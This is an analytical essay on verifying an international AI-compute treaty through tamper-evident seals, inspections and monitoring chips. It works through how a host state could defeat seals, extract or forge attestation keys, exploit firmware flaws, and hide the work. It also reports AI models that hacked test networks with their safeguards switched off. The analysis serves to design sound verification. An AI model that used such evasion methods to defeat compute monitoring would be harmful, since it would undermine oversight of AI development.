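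A review of more than 50 attacks suggests that most would have failed if the chips on the board had authenticated one another and encrypted their communications. Physical detection is still necessary to protect simple parts that cannot use encryption, and to guard against an attacker who wants to disable a device rather than read its secrets. But an agreement that spent its whole budget on cameras and X-rays would neglect authentication and encryption, which cost less.

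### From one device to a guarded hall

Most of these attacks involved one device and an attacker whom nobody was trying to catch. In a data centre, the attacker would have to repeat the work many times, possibly under surveillance. A secret run as large as DeepSeek's would need 2,048 chips, or 512 trays of four. With one seal per tray and the Los Alamos median of 43 seconds per seal, one practised person could defeat them all in about six hours, so the labour would not deter a state.

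Repeated openings increase the risk of exposure. If each of the 512 openings had an independent 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that none would be noticed would be 0.99^512, or about 0.6%. This calculation would not apply if the host could falsify the camera record for the whole hall, because the chances of noticing each opening would no longer be independent.

One break-in could also let the host misreport many machines. The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted, for example, could sign false reports on any computer. Inspectors could limit the damage by registering a separate key for each machine and rejecting duplicates. The host would then have to break into every machine it wanted to misreport.

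The inspectors and attackers in these tests are unrealistic too. Johnston and Garcia report that security managers often send their best inspectors, who know they are in a test and are unusually alert. This makes detection look easier than it is in daily work, though it also produces more false accusations. The attackers often have little time or money, and sometimes only one sample, which they must return undamaged. A state hosting thousands of monitoring devices could practise on identical ones for years.

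The public record leaves out most secret methods of attack. Academics publish their attacks, and Los Alamos published its results without the sensitive details, but intelligence services publish nothing willingly. One partial exception is a leaked catalogue of devices that the US National Security Agency used to spy on computers. Harrison and colleagues conclude that better design or implementation could stop all but a few of these devices, and hobbyists have built their own versions of several. But the catalogue is old. One device was designed for versions of Windows up to Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007.

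Johnston and Garcia add that a team searching for weaknesses cannot know when it has finished, since the best attack may be one nobody on the team thought of. Inspectors should assume that a state can defeat any seal or processor that amateurs or academics have defeated. The lack of a published defeat is much weaker evidence that a state cannot defeat a device.

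## Why the answer depends on who may enter the site

A seal provides information only when someone examines it, and under a treaty the host state controls access to the site. The seal's value therefore depends on its quality and on the host's political promise to admit inspectors, which the host can break in a day.

### Trust in both directions

Inspectors have to trust that the host will keep admitting them. If a host opens every rack for three years and then refuses entry, the inspectors have three years of good results but no way to check what happens next. The seals stay on the racks, but nobody outside the country can see whether they show signs of tampering.

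The host has to trust inspectors not to steal secrets, map the site for a later attack or leave a listening device behind. A host may fear that they will, with some basis, because in the 1990s American intelligence hid eavesdropping equipment in the monitoring system of the UN Special Commission, which was searching Iraq for banned weapons.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a general transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also weaken the host. Its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors see beyond what they need, and how much the rival already knows from satellites and spies. In a data centre, an inspector relying on human senses would notice the building's layout, the number of machines and how they connect, which is little beyond what they came to check.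 A hidden instrument could collect more. Harack and colleagues note that someone who records a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip's confidential computing is on. Hosts would therefore want to search whatever inspectors bring in.

Disclosing locations is harder for armed forces, which may not want a rival to know where all their chips are. States have disclosed more sensitive locations before. According to Baker, nearly all states declared the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian plants that international inspectors had been visiting. The attackers had other ways to find those plants, but governments will remember the attack when asked to declare their data centres.

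Measures that ease the host's fears, such as advance notice, escorts or covered equipment, also make tampering easier to hide. Negotiators therefore have to settle on a level of access between free entry and none.

### What a seal proves at four levels of access

| Access | What intact seals show | What the host could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise entry to any rack | Little tampering anywhere on the site, if the sample is large enough | Attacks that leave no marks |
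| Managed access | The same, but only for racks that inspectors may choose | Tampering in excluded areas, or marks it removes during the notice period |
| Perimeter only | Nobody opened the units that come out through the gate | Tampering with anything that stays inside |
| None | Nothing until access resumes | Everything except what the device itself reports |

If inspectors can enter the site without warning, seals work as their designers intended. Harack and colleagues propose starting with an intensive inspection that records all the hardware on the site and how it connects. This record is needed because an intact seal shows only that nothing has changed since somebody attached it. Inspectors would then return when the host wants to repair or replace equipment, when they suspect something, and at random.

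*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that this much access can also make up for technology that does not exist yet. One of its most promising examples is a limit on cabling. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to answer users' written questions but too slow for many groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, and the limit might take one to two years to introduce. But technicians can run a new cable in an afternoon, so the limit works only if inspectors come unannounced or cameras record the racks between visits.

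Managed access puts agreed limits on what inspectors see. Nuclear inspectors have accepted covers over sensitive objects and taken measurements from the outside. A data centre could cover screens and labels with little harm to the inspection, as long as the seals stay visible and the inspectors choose the racks. Closing off whole areas weakens the inspection much more. If a host with 100,000 chips excludes 5% of them on military grounds, inspectors cannot reach 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, and examining the other 95,000 would tell them nothing about these. The agreement could count all excluded chips against a small allowance, or require the host to bring out a few excluded racks that the inspector picks at random.

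Some disputes may depend on what a program does, and someone then has to read the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests using inspectors who live on the site and have little contact with their home country. Harack and colleagues would reserve a similar arrangement for disputes that automated checks cannot settle, and admit that the people involved would have to live apart from most of society for a time. Inspectors who only check seals would not need to be isolated in this way.

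Inspectors who may go only as far as the perimeter can count what enters and leaves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked partly this way. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. A missile is large and has to leave the factory before anyone can deploy it, whereas a trained AI model can leave over a network cable or on a drive in someone's pocket. Inspectors at the gate can examine the seal on a tray that comes out for repair, but the host can work undisturbed on every tray that stays inside.

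Perimeter access is more useful when the enclosure is small. Tampering inside a chip-sized enclosure probably takes a laboratory, so the host may have to bring laboratory equipment in through the gate or take the chip out through it. Inspectors at the gate could notice either if they had the right to search vehicles. The host could still have installed the equipment before the inspectors arrived, which is another reason for a thorough first inspection.

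An ordinary seal is useless if inspectors cannot enter the site, because they have only what the device sends them. The enclosure must then prevent the host from tampering without anyone's help. A cover that generates its own key helps a little, but if the device stops signing reports, the inspectors cannot tell whether someone damaged it or it broke down.

Harack and colleagues describe a possible way round this for military chips, though they call it highly speculative. Both sides would verify a small data centre inside a shipping container, and the host would then take it to a secret location. If the container lost contact for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the host would have to bring it back for inspection. The rival might try to find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and checking when the container's sensors registered it, so the sensors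 would have to be imprecise. A container with a rack's worth of chips would also have a fault every few weeks, and each repair could mean a trip back to the inspectors.

The answer also depends on whom the inspectors work for. Hosts may prefer inspections by their own regulator, which would report to an international body, or by experts from a third state. Harack and colleagues expect inspecting states to want direct access because it gives them more reliable information. If the host's own regulator checks the seals, the rival state has to trust the regulator's report. Photographs of the seals help little unless the rival can be sure they are new.

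### Inspection rights that states granted and withdrew

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues see it as a suggestive precedent for data centres because the visits were few, highly structured and mostly about counting specific hardware. If inspectors made 18 visits a year to a single site at random times, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one visit during a two-month training run. If the same visits were spread over ten sites, the chance at any one of them would be about 26%.

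In 2023, Baker counted New START among the inspection systems with no known major failure to detect a violation, but its inspections had already stopped for reasons unrelated to detection. The two sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that Western sanctions made it harder for its own inspectors to travel. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without inspections having resumed. The gap of nearly six years was long enough for 38 consecutive training runs as long as DeepSeek's.

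American satellites could still watch Russian missile silos and submarine bases during those years, and some earlier treaties had relied on such methods alone. If a host shuts inspectors out of a data centre, they have far fewer other ways to check compliance, because satellites cannot observe what the chips compute.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for managed access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them past the perimeter. Those five days could give a host time to tamper with sealed chips. One practised person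 might defeat the seals on 2,048 chips, enough for a DeepSeek-sized training run, in about six hours.

Under the convention, exit monitoring partly makes up for this delay. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the inspected state must start recording all vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors can later watch the exits themselves. At a data centre, this would make it harder to remove 2,048 chips but would not stop anyone from resealing them. An AI agreement that copied these rules would need a much shorter delay.

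No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation, which few governments want to make without strong evidence. The nuclear inspection system had a similar problem. Baker reports that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that makes such visits less politically difficult. An AI agreement should therefore make unannounced visits routine, so that a visit does not imply suspicion.

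Iran is the clearest case of lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier findings. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's cameras went on recording for more than a year, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, and the agency later concluded it could not restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. After the bombing in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the damaged plants. By November the agency had also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium, including about 440 kilograms at 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

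After a break in access, inspectors can weigh uranium again if they can find it. At a data centre, they can recount the chips but cannot observe the calculations run while they were away. A sealed device that kept counting during the break could supply a record of them, if its seal was intact and the inspectors still had the reference photographs. The host could prevent this only by defeating the seal or losing the device, and a lost device should count against the host just as a missing chip would. Tamper-evident hardware can therefore preserve evidence through a break in access, but a long break also gives the host more time to work on the seals undisturbed.

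### What an inspector can infer from a refusal

A host's refusal to admit an inspector is stronger evidence of cheating when honest hosts rarely refuse. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating, and that a cheating host would refuse entry 80% of the time. A refusal raises the probability of cheating to 64% if an honest host would refuse 5% of the time, but to only 18% if an honest host would refuse 40% of the time.

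States often have honest reasons for refusing inspections. Harack and colleagues cite research on Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons that many governments had assumed he was hiding. The US State Department judged that Russia had violated New START by refusing inspections, but did not conclude that Russia had far exceeded the treaty's limits.

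Managed access can help inspectors even though it restricts what they see. If a host refuses even a short, escorted visit with every screen covered, it has few innocent explanations for refusing.

A refusal also limits how much inspections can deter. Let *q* be the chance that the next visit would expose a cheating host, *C* the cost of exposure and *R* the cost of refusing the visit. The host will refuse whenever

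*R* < *q* × *C*.

A host that cheats therefore never loses more than *R*, however good the seals are. If *q* is 90% and the host would lose ten times as much from exposure as from a refusal, it will refuse, and the inspections will deter only violations worth less than *R*. States that rely on tamper-evidence have to agree beforehand on consequences for a refusal that are nearly as severe as those for a broken seal.

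The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a right to inspect, although Petrie and Aarne credit it with inspections, so the question of who may enter a site doesn't arise. Harack and colleagues give two reasons for this. Great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten their security, and effective checks would have given inspectors access to the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. Only the second reason clearly applies to AI. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would see a secret violation as a serious threat, so it would have more reason both to insist on inspections and to fear them.

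### Substitutes for entry

Cameras are the most obvious way to reduce the number of visits. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view and door controls whose records they could verify. Both would support the chips' attestations by letting outsiders check who has been near the machines. Aarne argues that commercial customers would also value such proof, but that the approach still needs research and precise standards before any agreement could require it.

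Joint cameras can extend the time between inspections from weeks to months, but they still depend on the host's promise of access. The cameras need seals, which someone must eventually visit the site to check. The host can also cut off the footage, as Iran did when it withheld recordings and then removed cameras. Even with footage, someone would have to match every opening of the hardware with an approved repair, because chips fail every day at a large site.

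Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, radar, microphones and vibration sensors, and say that this would not affect the host's security if the two sides do it correctly. That may be too optimistic, because sensors that can detect a screwdriver may also pick up conversations, and they themselves worry that vibration data could reveal a container's location. They propose analysing the data automatically, with code that the host has inspected, and releasing only the result. Both sides would then also have to trust the equipment that does the analysis.

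Portal monitoring requires less trust inside the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers existing fences and cameras probably sufficient for it if both sides can monitor them. Monitoring the portal can confirm that registered chips stay on the site and that no unregistered ones arrive, but it cannot show whether anyone has tampered with the chips inside, so it protects the register better than it protects the seals.

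Power logs provide weaker evidence. An inspector can compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw, and a large excess would suggest undeclared machines. Since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, another 2,048 would add about 2.7 megawatts, or 2%. An inspector could easily miss this at a site that mixes old and new chips or runs other kinds of computing. And if the host switches declared chips from permitted work to a forbidden run, total consumption may barely change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that a state could disguise training as other work by accepting, for example, a 20% loss of speed.

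One visit can make later power logs more useful. An inspector could read the code while the chips run an approved job, record the pattern of power use and network traffic, and then check remotely that the pattern stays the same. The inspector would need to return only when the pattern changed. But the host would have to let the inspector read its code, and a major software update would require another visit.

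The host can also send the chips to a neutral site, which Shavit allows for, instead of letting inspectors in. If each side tested the chips in turn, the last side to hold them could alter them, so Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where both sides work at the same time. Laboratory tests could find alterations that inspectors would miss in a server hall, but they would not cover the cables and machines left at the host's site. The host could also use the time between the chips' selection and shipment to hide any tampering. Inspectors at the gate could put their own seals on the shipment, but the host may have finished hiding the tampering by then.

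The most ambitious substitute is to put the data centre in a third country. Neither rival would have unlimited time alone with the chips, so the seals would be harder to defeat than in a data centre at home. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides control the building together, and that each might keep the right to wipe or destroy its memory devices in an emergency. A state that left the agreement could lose the computing power it kept there, which gives it a reason to stay. The two sides could move chips abroad gradually and in equal steps.

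The host country could still seize the building, and a rival could bribe or threaten the host. Few governments would send their most sensitive military work abroad. A small neutral centre used only to check samples of computation is more plausible than one that holds most of a country's chips. But inspectors would still have to inspect the chips at home to confirm that the samples came from those chips and that the chips had done no unrecorded work.

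### Feasibility and political cost

| Method | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* | Harack and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside data centres | High feasibility, under 1 year, for counting chips | Feasible, with little risk to secrets | Expertise exists, but visits are invasive and need many resources |
| Portal monitoring | High, under 2 years | Well-established methods | START I as a precedent for continuous monitoring |
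| Identifying training from power use | Medium, under 1 year | Not yet reliable | Energy monitoring plausible but unproven in practice |
| Neutral data centre | Medium, 1–6 years | Construction could start now, but security problems remain unsolved | Not assessed |

The ratings in the first column assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* reports low confidence in most of them. A rating of "high" means that no major technical obstacle is known. It does not indicate whether a government would admit inspectors under ordinary political conditions.

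The other two reports describe different kinds of visit, which is why they seem to disagree about how politically difficult inspections would be. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to examine activity logs and records of training runs as well as hardware. Harack and colleagues would leave sensitive data to automated checks and send people mainly to look at buildings, machines and connections. A visit to check seals, serial numbers and cables is of the second kind, and should be among the easiest inspections for a host to accept, as long as the host's military chips are somewhere else.

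Even so, a host can withdraw from visits, cameras and power logs all at once. An agreement could therefore require the host to switch off its accelerators whenever inspections stop and keep them off until inspections resume. Power use is a good indicator of whether chips are running, even though it reveals little about what they are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that a site's power draw, or possibly thermal imaging, could confirm a shutdown without anyone going inside. This would work best at sites where hospitals' or banks' computers don't share the building. A host acting in bad faith would ignore the rule, but it would find it harder to explain why its data centre was still giving off heat than to explain a dispute about inspectors' travel.

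## What a state can do that other attackers cannot

Inspectors who can enter a site still have to recognise what the host has done there. Amateurs and academics have defeated seals and secure processors with equipment costing $1,000 or less. A host state also has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, large staffs whose jobs require secrecy, and methods known only to its intelligence services. It may have helped to design or manufacture the monitoring device. It employs the guards, so nobody will interrupt the tampering.

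*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the problems that still need research.

### RAND's five levels and Ansari's three tiers

RAND, an American research organisation, devised the most widely used scale of attackers in AI security to help AI companies protect their models from theft (RAND, 2024). The scale grades single operations by "operational capacity", or OC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of research ideas.

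| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some training | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal group, industrial spies; also a company's own staff |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
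| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A treaty that limits AI could well be important enough to justify an OC5 operation.

The host is in a better position than the thieves RAND had in mind, because it already has the devices. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their models if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them at home, and a host that attacks the devices under a treaty always does so at home. But a host that wants to hide a large training run has to deceive the inspector about thousands of chips, whereas a thief needs to copy a model only once.

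Estimates of what states can do are also less reliable than estimates for other attackers. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Many of those with national security experience said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also found examples of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

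Ansari ranks attackers in three tiers, with companies at the bottom, well-funded non-state groups in the middle and states at the top. Signed firmware and other existing protections should in principle stop companies. Very small security circuits may not have room for the defences needed against the middle tier. Petrie's proposal, for example, allows about 40,000 transistors for each off-switch, which Ansari considers tight.

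Ansari's top tier roughly covers both OC4 and OC5, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100. Whether a state can afford to tamper with thousands of chips depends on which of these budgets it has.

### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

A declassified Cold War case shows how long a state's tampering can escape inspection. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the Soviet Union hid electronic implants in 16 IBM typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The implants recorded what secretaries typed and sent it by radio to a nearby listening post. The first one reached Moscow in October 1976, and the Americans did not find any until July 1984.

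American inspections had missed the implants. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters at the embassy but X-rayed only the parts connected with the power supply, assuming that any implant would involve it. Maneki explains that the implants ran on batteries at the time, so those parts looked normal. Her own list, however, includes a mains-powered implant that had arrived in November 1977, so the technician either did not examine that machine or missed the implant. The inspectors' radio equipment, much of it from the 1950s, also failed to pick up the very short transmissions. The design suggests that the Soviets knew which detectors the Americans used, and they could switch the implants off by remote control when inspectors were in the area.

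The Americans began a thorough search only after an ally found a different Soviet device in its own embassy and warned them in 1983. In Project GUNMAN, the NSA replaced the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and took about 11 tons of it to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade. There, about 25 people inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the images with those of a known standard. A technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and found the implant inside a metal bar that looked solid.

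Six of the 44 typewriters at Fort Meade had implants. Staff trained to make the same examination then found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad. A random sample of ten of the 44 typewriters would have had an 81% chance of including at least one with an implant. But *d*, the chance of recognising tampering on a machine that has it, was close to zero with the 1978 method, so a larger sample would not have helped.

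The Soviet Union also benefited from controlling the surroundings. Its intelligence service probably installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour for each. When the replacement equipment arrived, the Soviets shut off the embassy's lift after the first day for what they called preventive maintenance, so the Americans had to carry most of the equipment by hand.

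Poor records made the damage harder to assess. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not determine when the 16 machines had arrived or who had used them. A treaty's register of chips would need to keep its past entries for as long as the agreement lasts.

Inspectors of AI chips would start with some advantages that the embassy lacked. They would expect tampering, and they could photograph and X-ray each kind of device before installing it, as the NSA did with the replacement equipment. The NSA also sealed items in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce, used staples with microscopic markings and put light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened the doors. As far as the NSA knew, nobody interfered with the shipment, which is encouraging, but it would have believed the same if an attack had succeeded undetected.

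Treaty inspectors would also have less freedom than the Americans, who owned the typewriters and could take them home to dismantle. A host might not let a rival take away even one of its accelerators.

### The cost of opening 10,000 chips

Suppose, as an illustration, that a host has found a way to open an enclosure, make the device undercount and hide the marks. Each chip costs it $5,000 in supplies and use of equipment, and two days of a technician's work. For 10,000 chips, the cost is

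10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

and the work takes 20,000 working days, or 80 people for a year at 250 days each. The unit costs are invented, since no state publishes real ones.

Fifty million dollars exceeds the budget of an OC4 operation but is only 5% of an OC5 operation's budget. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that even North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. The largest data centres cost billions, so an extra $50 million will not deter a state that wants a forbidden model badly enough to break a treaty.

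Ansari's view that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one is true only if each chip is very expensive to attack. With $1 billion and 1,000 people, a state could spend $100,000 and 25 days of one person's work on each of 10,000 chips within a year.

Specialised equipment could be a tighter limit than money. If each chip occupied a laboratory instrument for two full days, the host would need 55 instruments running continuously for a year. Petrie and Aarne also mention the success rate. If 5% of attempts ruined the chip, the host would have about 500 dead chips that it could not safely show to inspectors. Under a strict rule on missing chips, these would count against the host.

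The number of people who know about the operation may worry a state more than the cost. If each person has an independent chance *h* of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that at least one of *m* people does so is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*m*.

The table uses the same invented unit costs and two guesses for *h*. Its smallest case is the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

| Chips opened | Cost | People for a year | Chance of a leak if *h* = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *h* = 1% |
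|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | $10 million | 16 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 10,000 | $50 million | 80 | 8% | 55% |
| 100,000 | $500 million | 800 | 55% | Over 99.9% |

The figures leave out guards, managers and the engineers who train the model, so more people would be involved. Everyone involved would also still know the secret after the work ended. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, 80 people over ten years would have the same 55% chance of a leak as 800 people in one year. A host in a hurry would need more people, such as 1,000 technicians to finish 10,000 chips in 20 working days.

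Nobody has measured *h*, and it surely varies between countries. Project GUNMAN provides evidence in both directions. The Americans at first kept the operation so secret that the technician who found the implant could not tell his wife, who also worked at the NSA. More people learned of it as the NSA warned other agencies and allies, and CBS News broadcast the story eight months after the discovery. The CIA director wanted to find the source but gave up because too many people knew.

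The Soviet side kept its secret for about eight years, even though the NSA judged that the device in the ally's embassy had required a large modern industry with many workers. Most of those workers probably did not know what they were making. A host could hide its purpose from suppliers in the same way, but it could hardly hide it from technicians who spend their days opening treaty seals.

### Attacks that leave the enclosure intact

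A host can avoid most of this work if it doesn't have to open the enclosures. Let *M* be the cost of finding a method of attack, *c* the cost of using it on one chip and *N* the number of chips. The total cost is

*M* + *N* × *c*.

*c* is large for physical tampering, so the cost and the workforce grow with every chip, but it may be close to zero for a flaw in the device's software. Finding the flaw could take a state's best specialists a year, but afterwards the host can use it on 100,000 devices almost as cheaply as on one. RAND similarly notes that states maintain attack methods for repeated use, so each further attack costs them much less than developing the method did.

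A software flaw could let the host run its own code on the monitoring processor or make the processor leave some work out of its count. Inspectors would find the seals intact and no sensors triggered. If they later discovered the flaw, the host could call it an ordinary bug. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to value this kind of deniability, and a state would value it too.

The inspector can ask for a software update to close a known flaw, but under the flexHEG design a device accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it. If the host's approval is required, the host can delay fixing a flaw it is exploiting. The agreement would need a deadline for security updates, after which the inspector stops accepting reports from devices without them.

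Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could also steal the keys used to authorise devices. The host could then present counterfeit devices as genuine and have them report whatever it liked, without tampering with the real ones.

The most far-reaching possibility is a weakness in the cryptography that would let the host work out devices' private keys from their public keys. The host could then forge attestation reports from any device without touching it. Devices that use the same kind of signature to check their firmware might also accept the host's software as genuine.

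A weakness of this kind affects every device that uses the same algorithm, and replacing the algorithm may be difficult. Petrie's off-switches use elliptic-curve signatures, and Ansari notes that the chips store their public keys in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. If elliptic-curve signatures failed, an update could not repair those chips.

A host could also exploit a weakness that it planted during design or manufacture, which calls for safeguards in production rather than inspections.

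### How AI changes the balance

AI is making software flaws cheaper to find, which lowers *M*. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a test against a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network did so only in April.

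Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also stresses that conditions were favourable, since the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

These conditions should reassure a company more than a treaty inspector. A host state can practise on its own monitoring devices with nobody watching, and a government with AI developers on its territory could probably obtain a model without safeguards. However, a good monitoring device would run a small amount of carefully checked code, unlike a company network with its many programs and users. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a better idea of how models do against individual targets. In the security firm's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra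 succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite".

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography itself. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

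Outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge an attestation. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies will not publish their methods. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but the same day three US federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

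For a treaty, the order in which people learned of the weaknesses matters as much as their severity. The companies told the US government first. If the United States and China had already been monitoring each other's chips with one of the affected algorithms, Washington would have known of a possible way to forge the reports on its own chips before Beijing knew of any problem. China could have the same advantage another time because, as the companies point out, laboratories outside the United States also do such research. New monitoring devices should therefore use the newer standards from the start, and their makers should be able to replace an algorithm without replacing the chip.

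AI also helps defenders. Both states could run their best models on the device's code before installing it, and if the code is small and openly published, they have a realistic chance of finding most flaws. AI might also help with physical inspections by comparing images, since human inspectors get tired. The technician who found the first typewriter implant said he could easily have missed it after so many hours of looking at X-rays. Even with this help, the host needs only one serious flaw that the defenders missed.

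AI may also reduce the number of people who have to keep the secret. A handful of people with a capable model might find a flaw that once took a large team to find, whereas opening 10,000 enclosures takes many technicians, however good the software is. This would make attacks that leave no physical marks more attractive, because they would cost less and fewer people could reveal them.

### What still constrains a covert state

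Petrie and Aarne accept that states have sophisticated means of attack, but expect intelligence services, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging to constrain some of these methods. They think rewards for whistleblowers could also help. Their argument is strongest for large-scale physical tampering, which involves many people and leaves thousands of altered chips that inspectors might pick for examination.

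Random visits do little against a software flaw or a forged signature, because neither leaves marks on the enclosure. Spies and whistleblowers can still expose the cheating. Suppose five people know about the flaw and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year. The chance of a leak is about 5%, and by the deterrence condition *p* × *C* > *G*, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain. But the host also has to train the forbidden model. If another 60 engineers know that the run is over the limit, even if they don't know how the host deceived the device, the chance of a leak rises to 48%, and a penalty just over twice the gain is enough.

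A host can lower these chances by paying its staff well, watching them and threatening their families. Whistleblowers are likely to be rarer where a government controls the press and the courts, so the same treaty may constrain one party more than the other. Intelligence services can also fail to find tampering. American services missed the typewriters for years, until an ally's discovery led the Americans to them. A government may also hesitate to act on a secret report if doing so would expose its source.

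Physical tampering carries a further risk for the host, because inspectors' methods improve. In 1978 American inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that they could not explain. The discovery of the implants six years later showed that it had been a clue. Inspectors of AI chips could keep their photographs, X-rays and a few devices removed at random, and examine them again whenever they learn of a new method. If a host has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 50 will contain about five of them. The inspectors may see nothing wrong with those five, but the host cannot be sure that they will still look normal in ten years. Because of the delay, re-examination is a poor way to stop a training run. It is more useful as a deterrent, provided that the penalty for an old violation is still large when the inspectors discover it.

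## Building monitoring hardware that both sides can trust

If someone plants a weakness in a monitoring device at the factory, the enclosure will show no signs of tampering and inspections will not find the weakness. The inspector could avoid this risk by building the device itself, but the host would then have a rival's electronics attached to its most valuable computers. The inspector has to know that the device reports truthfully, while the host has to know that it reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer and cannot damage or disable the chips. Either side could cheat the other if it had the finished device to itself for long enough.

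### Information barriers in warhead verification

Arms-control researchers met the same problem when planning how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with criteria agreed beforehand, and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* states that verification can succeed only if both parties have full confidence in the barrier.

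Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes how it works. A detector measures gamma radiation from a container, and an electronic unit checks whether the measurement matches the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means there is none or too little. The unit then deletes the measurement.

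A coloured light is easy to fake, and the inspector has no data to check it against. The two countries therefore agreed on a joint design, and each built a prototype from standard electronic parts. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module for a spare and then examine the parts for alterations. After a measurement, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one a cheating host would most want to alter.

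A flexHEG that reports only whether a training run stayed under the cap is also an information barrier, because a pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit. If 100,000 devices each gave one answer a day, a rival that had secretly rigged them all could extract only 100,000 bits daily, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 220,000 years. This protection fails if the device can send data another way, such as through a hidden radio transmitter.

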